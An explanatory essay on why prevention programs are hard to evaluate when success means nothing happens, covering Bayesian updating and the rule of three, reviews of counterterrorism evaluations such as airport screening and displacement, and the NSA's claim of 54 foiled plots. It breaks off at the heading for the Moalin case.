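# Evaluating prevention programs whose successes are non-events

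## Why it is hard to tell whether a prevention program worked

A prevention program is an organized effort to keep some harm from happening. Examples include airport screening, flood barriers, the surveillance of suspected terrorists and the repair of faulty computer code. Such programs are awkward to judge because each aims at a non-event, the absence of the harm. Nobody can count the attacks that did not take place the way a literacy teacher can count the children who now read. A plot that the police scared off before it took shape leaves no trace, so it looks the same as a plot that nobody ever thought of.

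If a government starts a security program and no attack occurs in the next ten years, three explanations fit the record: there was little threat to begin with, the threat was real and the program worked, or the threat was real and the program did nothing to reduce it, but by luck no attack occurred. Choosing among them requires estimating the counterfactual (what would have happened without the program), and especially the base rate (how often the harm occurs in a given period without a program). A decade without attacks would be expected anyway if the base rate was one attack in a thousand years, but if it was one every two years, something almost certainly prevented them.

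### What ten quiet years are worth

We can use invented numbers to estimate how much the quiet decade should change anyone's mind. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 0.1% if there is little threat. If the threat is real, suppose it is 5% with a program that fails and 2.5% with a program that works. If the years are independent, the chance of ten quiet years is the chance of one quiet year raised to the tenth power. For the working program, that is 0.975^10, or about 0.776.

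Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on new evidence, turns these chances into degrees of belief. One multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by the chance of ten quiet years under it, then rescales the three results so that they add up to one. Somebody who began with no favorite would move like this:

| Explanation | Yearly chance of an attack | Chance of ten quiet years | Belief before | Belief after |
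|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little threat | 0.1% | 0.990 | 33% | 42% |
| Real threat, program works | 2.5% | 0.776 | 33% | 33% |
| Real threat, program fails, luck holds | 5% | 0.599 | 33% | 25% |

A quiet decade leaves belief that the program works almost unchanged, while strengthening the sceptic's case for doubting the threat. An official who cites the decade as proof of success is therefore citing evidence that supports the sceptic somewhat better than it supports the program.

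Ten quiet years are weak evidence that a prevention program works. If the yearly chance of the event is 5% and a working program halves it, the probability of ten quiet years is 0.776 if the program works and 0.599 if it fails. The likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another, is therefore about 1.3, which would move even odds to roughly 56%. Each further quiet year multiplies the ratio by only 1.026, so it would take about 115 quiet years to reach a ratio of 20, enough to move even odds to about 95%. A program that halved the risk would have only about a 5% chance of going that long without an event, so it would probably never produce evidence that strong. Even a program that cut the yearly chance to zero would need about 58 quiet years.

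A single attack in the ten years would have been much more informative, though mostly about the threat. The same calculation would then lower the probability of "little threat" to about 2%, with 38% for the program working and 60% for its failing.

Starting beliefs affect the conclusion more than the ten years of evidence do. A sceptic who begins 80% sure that there is little threat, and divides the other 20% evenly among the remaining explanations, ends 85% sure. A defender who begins 80% sure that the program works ends just under 80% sure. Both updated correctly on the same evidence, but they still disagree about as much as before.

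### The rule of three

Another way to interpret a clean record is to ask how high the risk could be without making that record surprising. The statisticians James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand gave a simple rule for this in 1983, and Eypasch (1995) urged surgeons to use it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. After n trials without an event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n. If the risk in each trial is p, the chance of n trials without an event is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, this is close to 3/n once n is larger than about 30.

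After ten years without an attack, the rule puts the upper limit on the yearly chance of an attack at 30%, and the exact formula puts it at 26%. The record therefore cannot rule out an average of one attack every four years at the usual 95% confidence level. All three explanations in the table imply yearly chances far below that limit. Lowering the limit to 5% would take about 60 years without an attack. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limits for these series ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

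People often want a best guess of the risk as well as an upper limit. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, proposes 2/(5n). One of its examples resembles the security program. A hospital had seen two complications in about 500 insertions of feeding tubes, a rate of 0.4%. It then required a radiologist to check each tube on an x-ray, and the next 125 insertions went without a known complication. By the rule of three, the new risk could be as high as 2.4%, so nobody could say that the check had helped. Quigley, Revie and Dawson's formula gives 0.32%, which they interpret as a reduction. That interpretation looks generous, because at the old rate of 0.4%, 125 insertions in a row would go without a complication about 61% of the time even without the check. This is nearly the same as the chance of ten quiet years under a program that fails. For ten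 quiet years, the formula gives a risk of 4% a year, which lies between the rates for a program that works and one that fails, so it does little to show which kind the program is.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object to the rule of three and recommend starting from an explicit prior, a distribution that describes what one believed about the risk before seeing the data. Many analysts try to avoid stating such beliefs by choosing a "noninformative" prior, which is meant to let the data determine the result. This does not work with zero events, because the 95% upper bound for ten trials ranges from almost nothing to about 24% depending on which of the usual noninformative priors the analyst picks. In one of the paper's examples, a new contrast agent for medical imaging causes no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule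 of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. A prior centered on the old agent's record lowers the bound to 0.11%.

They also show that a cautious estimate can mislead. In one screening program, a newborn tested positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. An analyst who used the rule of three as a safely high estimate of the false alarm rate would put the chance that the baby was ill at 1.8%, compared with 5.3% using a prior based on expert knowledge of the test. An evaluator could make the same mistake with a prevention program. If no events occurred in the ten years before the program, using the 26% upper limit as the base rate would make the program look much more effective than a lower estimate of the danger would.

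### Outputs and outcomes

Because non-events are so hard to interpret, agencies tend to report a program's outputs instead of its outcomes. Outputs are what the program does or produces, such as passengers screened or grants paid. Outcomes are the changes in the world that the program is for, such as fewer attacks or less damage. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for the US Congress, makes the same distinction in *Program Evaluation* (2021), a glossary for federal agencies. The glossary defines efficiency as the ratio of inputs to either outputs or outcomes. An agency can therefore show rising efficiency, measured as screenings per dollar, without knowing whether screening reduces attacks.

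Outputs can show whether a program was carried out. If the screeners never turned up for work, the program can hardly have stopped anyone at the checkpoint. But ten million screenings would take place whether or not any of the passengers meant harm, and whether or not the screeners would have caught one who did, so that count is about equally likely under each of the three explanations. Arrests and seizures look more like outcomes, but they are also ambiguous, since a rising count can mean better policing or more criminals.

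What GAO calls an impact evaluation goes further and estimates what would have happened in the program's absence.

### The preparedness paradox and its mirror image

After a quiet decade, people usually judge the danger by how little happened rather than by applying Bayes' rule. The preparedness paradox is the tendency to think a danger was exaggerated when preparation limited the harm. *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025), by the economist Alex Tabarrok on Marginal Revolution, describes a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as a predicted disaster that never came. One reason it never came was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut the use of ozone-depleting chemicals. Tabarrok argues that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit the prophet gets afterward.

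Contreras, Dönges and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Pandemics*, explain how the illusion arises in an epidemic. When a disease sends many of its victims to intensive care, hospitals overflow at a low level of infection, so a successful policy has to keep infections below that level. At such levels hardly anyone knows a person who is ill. If one person in 10,000 is infected, somebody with 150 acquaintances has about a 1.5% chance of knowing a case. A common cold, which nobody tries to suppress, is by contrast always going round among one's friends. The milder disease is the more visible one, and people who see no illness around them may take the restrictions for an overreaction. (Contreras and colleagues call this the prevention paradox, a name that epidemiologists also use for a different idea: that most cases of a disease can come from the many people at low or moderate risk.)

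It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake. Officials who guard against a danger that never existed also see nothing happen, and they credit their program. People have long argued over whether the night of the Y2K rollover was uneventful because of the computer repairs or because there was no real danger. Pointing out the preparedness paradox cannot settle such an argument, because the night would have been uneventful whether the program was successful or needless. The 0.776 in the table already allows for the fact that success would look like this.

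A society that does nothing to prevent a disaster can also have a clean record. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) describes two imaginary civilizations, one that watches for asteroids and deflects them and one that ignores them. The second considers its policy a success until an asteroid strikes, and then nobody is left to see that it failed. With a 5% yearly chance of extinction, about 599 of 1,000 such civilizations would still exist after ten years, all with no disaster on record. This argument applies only to harms that leave no observers, so it is raised about the absence of nuclear war but has little bearing on floods or bombings, which survivors can count. The civilization that deflects asteroids also has better evidence than the absence of strikes, because it has seen the asteroids coming.

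A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. It is direct evidence that luck prevented a disaster, yet people often take it as a sign of safety. Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger the next time and make riskier choices (presented in Schneier on Security, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, 2015).

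### What can make the counterfactual visible

The most direct remedy is to compare people or places that had the program with others that went without it. A randomized trial assigns the program by chance. A quasi-experiment compares treated and untreated cases that were not randomly assigned, and corrects as far as possible for the differences between them. For example, an evaluator might compare trends in protected and unprotected towns before and after a program starts, or compare applicants just above and just below a funding cut-off. Epidemics sometimes provide a comparison without a planned study. Contreras and colleagues note that during COVID-19, many people in regions that acted late or too weakly knew of infections or severe cases firsthand.

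The UK government's central guidance on evaluation, the *Magenta Book* (2026), says comparison-group methods need a truly comparable group, good enough data, and an effect large enough to stand out from ordinary variation. Evaluation is easier when a program starts in phases, and harder when it launches nationwide all at once, keeps changing, or works alongside several others. National counterterrorism programs tend to have all three problems, and attacks are so rare that even a large effect would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. Attackers can also move from guarded targets to unguarded ones, which makes the comparison overstate the benefit. Where no comparison group exists, the guidance points evaluators to methods that test each link in the supposed chain from program to result, and Bayesian updating is one way to weigh the evidence. These methods can support a claim that the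 program contributed, but they can't give a precise estimate of how much.

Evaluators can also count smaller, more frequent harms. Suppose that minor attacks normally average 20 a year, occur independently of one another, and would be halved by a working program. If a year with the program brings 10, that count is about 21 times more probable if the program works than if it does nothing. That one year of minor attacks provides as much evidence as 115 years without a large one. But a program that reduces minor attacks may not prevent large ones, since a measure that stops vandals may do nothing against a trained team. The records also have to be good. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries, where no reports from 99% of a population is much better evidence that burglary is rare than no reports from 10%, provided that people answer truthfully.

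Evaluators can also run covert tests, in which authorized testers make unannounced attempts to get past a safeguard. Repeated tests measure how often the safeguard fails. If sixty tests produce no failures, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 5%, and an agency can collect this evidence much faster than by counting years without an attack. The tests show how well the safeguard works against the methods the testers try, but not how many real attackers there are or how many the safeguard deterred. A sceptic can therefore accept every result and still argue that there was little threat.

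The remaining option is to use a model to estimate how much harm would have occurred without the program, based on what is known about what causes that harm. An engineer can work out how far a river would have risen without a levee and what the water would have ruined. The UK government advises evaluators to build on observed data where they can and not to rely too heavily on modeled figures or assumptions. How hard this advice is to follow depends on the hazard. An engineer can check a flood model against floods in unprotected towns. There is far less data for checking a model of what terrorists would have attempted, and much of its result comes from the base rate the evaluator assumed.

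## Counterterrorism programs: what reviewers found when they looked for evaluations

US spending on homeland security outside the Defense Department rose from $9 billion in 2000 to $32 billion in 2005. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) looked for studies that had tested whether counterterrorism measures reduce terrorism. The Campbell Collaboration, which sponsors systematic reviews in social policy, published their review, *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*. In a systematic review, researchers search for all studies on a question under rules fixed in advance, then assess them together. Among more than 20,000 reports on terrorism, the reviewers found seven studies that had tested a measure with even moderate rigor.

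### From 20,000 reports to seven studies

Lum and colleagues started with 14,006 articles going back to 1971, more than half of them from 2001 and 2002. They read the abstracts of the peer-reviewed ones and classed only about 3% as empirical, even though they counted any analysis of data, numerical or not. Another 1% were case studies, and the remaining 96% were thought pieces, in which an author discussed an issue or offered an opinion.

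Adding books, government reports and unpublished papers took the total past 20,000. The team then searched titles and abstracts for words such as "evaluation", "effectiveness" and "works", which left 354 documents that hinted at an evaluation: 64 books and 290 shorter pieces. Many of these used the words without reporting an evaluation. The team obtained 38 of the books, one of which reported an evaluation. Of the shorter pieces, 94 had promising abstracts, and the team obtained 79 of those. The final count of evaluations could be slightly too low because the team could not find copies of the other 26 books and 15 shorter pieces.

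That left 80 documents. The reviewers kept only those that tested for a link between a program and a result, even with a simple correlation, which excluded 59. Some of these described how a program ran, asserted that it worked, or reported surveys of whether people felt prepared for another attack. Others called for an evaluation but didn't include one.

Lum and colleagues rated the remaining 21 studies on a five-point scale of research quality, on which a randomized experiment earns a 5 and a simple correlation earns a 1 or 2. They used 3 as a guide for the cut-off. A study could qualify by comparing cases with and without the measure, by controlling statistically for other influences, or by following a series of counts from before the measure to after it. Requiring randomized experiments would have left them with no studies to report. Ten studies qualified, but three were medical: a simulation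 of smallpox vaccination, a test of a nerve-agent treatment on monkeys, and a blood test for anthrax. The team set these aside because each belonged to a larger medical literature that the search had not covered.

The seven remaining studies are not fully independent of one another. Four were written or co-written by Walter Enders, Todd Sandler or Jon Cauley, five use versions of the same chronology of terrorist incidents, and all seven track counts over time. They cover a handful of measures. The wider literature also discusses gas masks, hostage negotiation and blast-resistant luggage, but the reviewers found no rigorous test of any of them. Their search was limited to English, and they had no access to evaluations that governments keep secret.

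### Why researchers could measure the effect of metal detectors

*An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, published by the economist William Landes in 1978, is the oldest of the seven studies. It counts 124 hijackings of US airliners between 1968 and 1972, including failed attempts. From January 5, 1973, airlines had to search every passenger and carry-on bag for weapons. There was one hijacking that year and ten more over the next three years.

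This puts an evaluator in a far better position than the quiet decade at the start of the previous section. If hijackings had continued independently of one another at their earlier average of about 25 a year, the chance of seeing one or none in 1973 would have been less than one in a billion, so something had changed. But the calculation does not show that screening was the cause, and hijackings were not independent, since a successful one tended to inspire others. Some kinds were also becoming less common before the detectors arrived. In 1969, 96% of hijackers tried to reach Cuba, but by 1972 only 25% did, after word had spread of how Cuba treated them. Hijackers who demanded a ransom and a parachute had succeeded once in 18 attempts, and these attempts had stopped by the end of 1972.

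Landes therefore needed a counterfactual that allowed for such changes. He fitted a statistical formula to the years before 1973, relating the number of hijackings to the chances of capture and prison, the length of sentences and other influences. Using this formula, he forecast that 52 to 71 hijackings would have taken place through September 1976 without mandatory screening if the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level of 81%. Since 11 took place, he estimated that screening and the higher chance of capture had prevented 41 to 60.

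Some people thought hijacking was a worldwide fad that would have died out anyway. Foreign figures give this idea some support. Evans, in *Aircraft Hijacking*, counted nine foreign aircraft hijacked in the first eight months of 1973, compared with about 23 expected at the average foreign rate in Landes's figures for 1968 to 1972. Landes tested the idea in two ways. He first added foreign hijackings to his formula as a measure of the fad's strength. Halving foreign hijackings would have removed 15% to 19% of US hijackings in the peak years, while raising the chance of capture from its 45% average to 80% would have removed 55% to 63%. He then used the American deterrence figures to predict hijackings abroad. If the link between deterrence and hijacking was only a coincidence of timing, it should have appeared there too, but none of the effects was statistically significant.

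Landes estimated the net cost of screening at $194 million, or $3.2 million to $4.7 million for each hijacking prevented, not counting the passengers' time.

The effect of the metal detectors alone is harder to estimate. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, note that three measures began within about a month of one another in early 1973: the detectors, an agreement between the United States and Cuba to return or prosecute hijackers, and a requirement for police officers at every passenger checkpoint. They analyzed the number of days between attempts, using more than 800 hijackings worldwide up to 1985. Their results imply that the rate of new attempts on flights from US airports fell by about 80% after February 1973, but an analysis of dates can't divide that fall among measures that began together. If Landes attributes all of the increase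 in the chance of capture after 1972 to the agreement with Cuba, the cost of preventing one hijacking by screening rises to as much as $9.25 million.

### Displacement

A count of hijackings alone cannot show whether terrorists gave up or did something else. When one target, method or place is protected, the harm may shift to another, which is called displacement. To look for this, *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly counts of several types of international attack from 1968 to 1988. It combined vector autoregression, which predicts the count of each type from the recent counts of all the types, with intervention analysis, which typically adds a variable that is 0 before a policy begins and 1 afterward. That variable's coefficient measures how far the count moved from its expected level when the policy started. Because the model includes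 all the types of attack together, it can show a fall in one alongside a rise in another.

Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, while there were more kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. In *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) explain that hostage-takers switched to kidnapping because, like hijacking, it can bring ransom, prisoner releases and publicity, but it does not require passing through a metal detector. In the 1970s, kidnappings caused more casualties than hijackings.

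Lum and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled the findings of the seven studies. The figures below are average changes in the number of incidents per period, which was three months in most of the studies.

| Measure | What the studies counted | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport screening | Hijackings | −6.3 | −8.8 to −3.1 |
| Airport screening | Other attacks | +6.8 | +3.7 to +9.8 |
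| Protection of embassies and diplomats | Attacks of all types | −0.5 | −2.2 to +1.3 |
| Military retaliation | Attacks of all types, short term | +15.3 | +3.5 to +27.2 |

All the screening results together averaged a fall of about one incident, which was not statistically significant. Lum and colleagues rightly offer the pooled numbers only as illustrations. They drew 86 findings from seven studies, and many of the findings concern the same few events, so the confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The averages also count a threat and a kidnapping as one incident each.

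The evidence that hijackings fell is stronger than the evidence that hijackers switched to other attacks. Most of these studies rely on a chronology that counts the diversion of a domestic US flight to Cuba for political purposes, including asylum, as an international terrorist incident. A hijacker who wanted to reach Cuba had little reason to kidnap someone instead. Some of the people the metal detectors stopped therefore probably did not go on to take hostages elsewhere, and something other than the detectors may have caused part of the rise in other attacks.

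Hijackers also found ways around the detectors. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe a partial revival of hijacking between 1978 and 1981, when some hijackers carried plastic guns and others threatened to ignite bottles of liquid they claimed was flammable. An evaluation that stopped in 1976 would have missed this, and none of these studies can show whether airport screening works today.

### Retaliation, resolutions and harsher penalties

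The largest number in the table is an increase in attacks after military retaliation. In April 1986 the United States bombed Libya after an attack on a West Berlin discotheque killed and injured American service members. Attacks on US and British interests rose sharply over the next three months. The increase consisted mostly of threats and minor bombings without casualties, which take few resources to carry out. According to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, attacks returned to their earlier average within about a year. Enders and Sandler found no noticeable long-term effect from the raid and two tougher American laws of 1984. One study that Lum and colleagues excluded as too weak suggested that the raid did deter attacks on US targets in the long run.

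United Nations resolutions had no measurable effect on their own. Hijackings fell after a resolution accompanied by metal detectors, but not after one without them. A UN convention on crimes against diplomats also had no discernible effect.

Whether harsher penalties reduce hijacking remains open, because the only evidence is a single study by Landes, and the reviewers interpret it differently than Landes does. Lum and colleagues report no statistically discernible effect, while Landes lists longer sentences among the influences that significantly reduced hijacking. The reviewers took their figures from the version of the analysis that includes foreign hijackings, but Landes writes that including them mainly changed the result for the chance of going to prison and left the effect of sentence length much the same.

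### The count since 2006

Researchers have done more evaluations since then. *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism* (Sydes, Hine and colleagues, 2023) is an evidence map, which shows what questions researchers have studied but does not pool their results. The reviewers started with 63,763 records published between 2002 and 2021 and kept 70 studies: 52 strong quasi-experiments, 16 randomized trials and two systematic reviews. Fifty-eight of the studies dealt with policing, and few with courts or prisons.

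The counts of seven and 70 studies measure different things, so the increase doesn't show a tenfold improvement. Sydes and colleagues covered only criminal justice, and they included studies of any outcome, such as citizens' views of the police and changes in officers' attitudes. Together, the 70 studies used 50 different measures. Terrorism was among the most common, but very few studies measured extremism or radicalization, which many prevention programs try to reduce.

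There is even less evidence for programs that work with individuals. In case management, a team assesses someone who seems to be moving toward violence and arranges support, such as mentoring. For a 2024 Campbell review, Marsden, Lewis and their colleagues searched nearly 70,000 papers in seven languages and found no eligible study of whether case management reduces radicalization. They found 46 studies of how agencies carry it out (a later article, *Counter-radicalisation case management interventions* (2025), counts 47). These studies show that experienced staff and good relations between agencies make the work run better, but not whether clients would have turned to violence without case management.

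*Non-Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation*, a December 2025 review by Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, looked at children and teenagers outside the criminal justice system. Only one of its 29 studies, a quasi-experiment from 2019, was suitable for assessing effectiveness. All the young people in that study attended a group program, and some also received individual support at home. The odds of joining a violent extremist group were about 82% lower for those with the extra support (odds ratio 0.181, confidence interval 0.037 to 0.896), though the true reduction could be anywhere from 10% to 96%. Lewis and colleagues judged the study to have a serious risk of bias and drew no conclusion about effectiveness from it. Even without that risk, the study could have measured only the effect of adding home support, because everyone in it attended the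 group program.

### Why there are so few evaluations

Lum and colleagues attribute the shortage of evaluations partly to the fact that terrorist attacks are rare and the people who plan them hide. They also cite official secrecy and a reluctance to experiment. Glazzard's *Improving the Evaluation of Interventions to Counter and Prevent Terrorism* lists 22 obstacles, drawn from 25 papers and interviews with 15 experts. One is the difficulty of measuring a non-event, and several of the experts thought low base rates were a particular problem in this field.

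When violence is rare, a trial needs a very large sample to detect whether a program reduces it. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 participants would otherwise commit violence, and that a program halves this risk. A randomized trial would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. No program for people at risk of radicalization is likely to enroll that many. A much smaller trial can measure attitudes, but researchers then have to show that those attitudes predict violence.

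Other obstacles have more to do with people's choices than with statistics. Some agencies keep evaluations unpublished for security reasons, and several of Glazzard's interviewees suspected that funders and the organizations they pay also prefer not to reveal how little a project achieved. One said that funders are unwilling to invest in rigorous methods. Another thought that funders pass over programs with modest goals and back ones that promise too much. Evaluators often start work only when a program is ending. By then they cannot record what conditions were like at the start, so they can do little more than count outputs.

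Glazzard's interviewees disagreed about randomized trials. Opponents argued that it is wrong to withhold help from someone at risk of radicalization. Supporters replied that nobody knows whether an untested program helps, and that no program reaches everyone anyway. The supporters have the stronger argument, at least for small programs with measurable short-term aims, and the 16 trials that Sydes and colleagues found show that such trials are possible. Secrecy may also decrease in time. Lum and colleagues recall that police departments once thought it impossible to give crime data to researchers, though many now do.

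### More studies, but how much knowledge?

*Dealing with uncertainty* (van Um and Pisoiu, 2015) surveyed the research that followed the 2006 review and concluded that the growing number of studies had produced an "illusion of knowledge". Most of the studies covered three countries (Israel, Britain and the United States) and a few policies, such as the targeted killing of terrorist leaders. Researchers also disagreed about what success meant. One scholar judged American drone strikes effective because they had killed leaders and an estimated 3,300 militants. Critics pointed to civilian deaths, damaged relations with Pakistan and new recruits for the militants.

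Van Um and Pisoiu want researchers to separate outputs from outcomes, and to divide outcomes into the direct effect on a terrorist group and any change in the amount of terrorism. Freezing a group's bank accounts affects it directly, but the group may find other money and attack as often as before. They criticize one study for comparing attacks in Afghanistan before and after targeted killings without allowing for the other policies in force at the time. Few of the studies they found used an explicit counterfactual.

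It is disputed whether the field's evaluations are worse than those in other fields. The best evidence that they are is a 2017 comparison, cited by Glazzard, of 126 evaluations of programs against violent extremism with 67 evaluations of programs that help people leave gangs. The researchers rated 64% of the extremism evaluations low in quality and none high, compared with 15% low and 30% high for the gang evaluations. Gang members also have reasons to hide from researchers, so secrecy among the subjects cannot explain the whole gap, though gangs are much more common than terrorist groups. Some of Glazzard's interviewees attributed the field's weaknesses to its being new. One thought its evaluations were more rigorous than those in peacebuilding, and another said that few fields match the standards of medicine. Both may be right, but neither remark contradicts the comparison with gangs.

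### No evidence of effect and evidence of no effect

These reviews do not show whether most counterterrorism measures work. Case management, for example, has no eligible study of its effectiveness, so it could have saved many people from violence or none. Lewis and colleagues note that missing research on the programs for young people does not mean those programs are ineffective. If funders do withhold disappointing results, the lack of a published evaluation is weak evidence against a program, because so few programs are rigorously evaluated at all.

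A study can also have too little data to answer the question. Dugan and colleagues report that the airport measures of early 1973 significantly reduced hijackings by people without terrorist motives but not hijackings by terrorists. They estimate a fall of about 63% in the first group and 47% in the second. The estimate for terrorists is based on 123 hijackings, compared with 700 for the other group, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 76% to a rise of 17%. A difference this large between the groups could easily arise by chance, and Dugan and colleagues call the support for it weak. The study therefore does not show that the measures failed to reduce hijackings by terrorists.

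Evidence of no effect would be an estimate close to zero, with an interval narrow enough to rule out any worthwhile benefit. The pooled result for embassies comes closest, at half an incident fewer per period. But it averages different kinds of attack, and Enders and Sandler found that in the long run fortified embassies suffered fewer barricade missions while assassinations increased. Attackers who could no longer get into the compound targeted diplomats outside it. The average is near zero at least partly because these two changes offset each other.

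## NSA surveillance and the claim of 54 foiled plots

Secrecy is one reason few counterterrorism programs have published evaluations, and it means the public learns about their results mainly from the officials in charge. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), exposed two secret surveillance programs. The agency's leaders replied that the programs had helped to prevent more than 50 terrorist events. Within weeks the number was 54, and politicians were citing it as the number of attacks the NSA had stopped.

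A list of cases is better evidence than a decade with few attacks, because other people can check what happened in each case. Secret surveillance is also easier to evaluate in one respect than a checkpoint or a fence. Few people knew of these programs before 2013, so the programs could not have deterred many attackers. Nearly all of their effect had to come through leads that the NSA passed to the FBI and other agencies, and there are records of such leads.

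### The two programs behind the number

The telephone records program rested on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, an antiterrorism law from 2001. David Medine, then chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, explained the program to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014). Every day, certain telephone companies gave the NSA nearly all their call records. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then see all the numbers in contact with that number, all the numbers in contact with those, and their contacts in turn. If each telephone had 100 different contacts, one search could cover about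 a million numbers.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed the government to collect the contents of messages as well. American communications companies had to hand over the emails and calls of foreigners whom the agencies believed to be abroad. A special court approved the general procedures once a year, and the agencies chose the targets. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The older alternative is a separate court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the government must generally show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent to get such an order.

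Officials defended the two programs together, but Section 702, which was aimed at foreigners, was involved in far more of the successes they claimed. The program that covered the calls of most Americans therefore got much of its reputation from Section 702.

### How the figure grew and shrank

General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told a House committee on June 18, 2013 that the programs, "together with other intelligence", had helped prevent potential terrorist events over 50 times since 2001, according to DW's *NSA* (2013). President Obama soon made the claim without these qualifications. *Do NSA’s Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, a study by the Washington think tank New America, quotes him telling an audience in Berlin that the information had averted at least 50 threats and saved lives.

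The Daily Herald's *Surveillance prevented 54 terror cases, NSA says* reported the breakdown Alexander gave in a speech in Baltimore later that month. He counted 42 plots and 12 cases of people who had given terrorists material support, such as money. Thirteen of the 54 cases had some connection to the United States, 25 were in Europe, 11 in Asia and five in Africa. Representative Mike Rogers and the House intelligence committee, which he chaired, put the same regional figures on a two-page sheet headed *54 Attacks in 20 Countries Thwarted By NSA Collection*. The heading called all 54 cases attacks, although Alexander had not counted 12 of them as plots. In July, Rogers told the House that the programs had stopped attacks 54 times "both here and in Europe", although 16 of the cases were in Asia or Africa.

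ProPublica's *How the NSA's Claim on Thwarted Terrorist Plots Has Spread* found that Alexander had usually claimed only that the programs "contributed to our understanding" of the 54 cases. But a slideshow bearing his name credited the NSA with foiling 54 plots, and at least six members of Congress, three television networks and the *New York Times* made similar statements. A program can add to officials' understanding of a plot without changing whether the plot succeeds.

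The number shrank when senators asked about it. At a hearing in July 2013 the NSA's deputy director, John Inglis, could point to only one case that came close to depending on the telephone records. In October, Alexander agreed with Senator Patrick Leahy that not all 54 cases were plots and that only 13 had some connection to the United States. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) puts the number of cases that involved the telephone records at 12. (These are not the 12 cases of material support: they include a plot to bomb the New York subway.)

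Reducing the count from 54 to 13 is partly unfair to the NSA, since preventing an attack in Europe also counts as a success. But officials published so little about the foreign cases that outsiders could not check them.

### Four questions about four cases

The term "foiled attack" implies that there was a plot and that somebody stopped it. Crediting a particular program also requires knowing whether it supplied the lead, and whether another lawful tool would have done so in time. In 2013, officials defending the programs chose four of the 54 cases to declassify. These four are probably stronger evidence for the programs than the average case, unless the best cases were too sensitive to publish.

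| Case | Was there a plot? | Did someone stop it? | Which program supplied the lead? | Would another lawful tool have worked in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York subway | Yes, and an attack was near | Yes | Section 702 | Possibly |
| New York Stock Exchange | Only the beginnings of one | There was little to stop | Section 702 | Unclear |
| Danish newspaper | Yes | Yes | Not Section 215; officials did not credit Section 702 | Yes, FBI methods other than Section 215 |
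| Basaaly Moalin | No, he sent money to a terrorist group | Prosecutors convicted him | Section 215 | Probably |

In September 2009 Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, emailed an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan to ask how to mix explosives. The NSA was monitoring the courier under Section 702 and alerted the FBI, which identified Zazi and followed him to New York, where he planned to bomb the subway. The FBI disrupted the plot partly by accident. Agents showed Zazi's photograph to an imam, who told Zazi about their questions, and Zazi abandoned the attack and flew home. Agents arrested him a week later.

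Investigators used the telephone records only after the emails had exposed Zazi. The records revealed a previously unknown phone number for an accomplice, Adis Medunjanin, but the FBI already knew about Medunjanin and did not arrest him until January 2010. It is harder to say whether the NSA needed Section 702 to read the emails. A known al-Qaeda courier would probably have met the standard for an individual court order, but the government would have had to apply for one before Zazi wrote to the courier.

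The Stock Exchange case also began with Section 702. While monitoring an extremist in Yemen, the NSA found a contact in Kansas City, Khalid Ouazzani, and the FBI traced others through him. Sean Joyce, the FBI's deputy director, told Congress that this had thwarted a plot to bomb the exchange, as reported in MPR News' *NSA director defends surveillance, says Wall Street plot foiled* (2013). The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board said the plan was in its "very initial stages", and New America called it notional. The men were convicted, but it is doubtful that there was an attack to foil. The telephone records only showed connections that the FBI had already found by other means.

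David Coleman Headley, a Chicago businessman, had helped plan the 2008 attack on Mumbai. When the FBI arrested him in October 2009, he was plotting an attack on a Danish newspaper that had printed cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad. That plot was real, but investigators had identified Headley without the telephone records, and the phone numbers the NSA supplied only confirmed information the FBI already had. In its sheet, the House committee credits Section 702 only with helping to investigate Headley and his associates abroad. A fair tally would also count the Mumbai attack as one that nobody prevented.

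### The Moalin case

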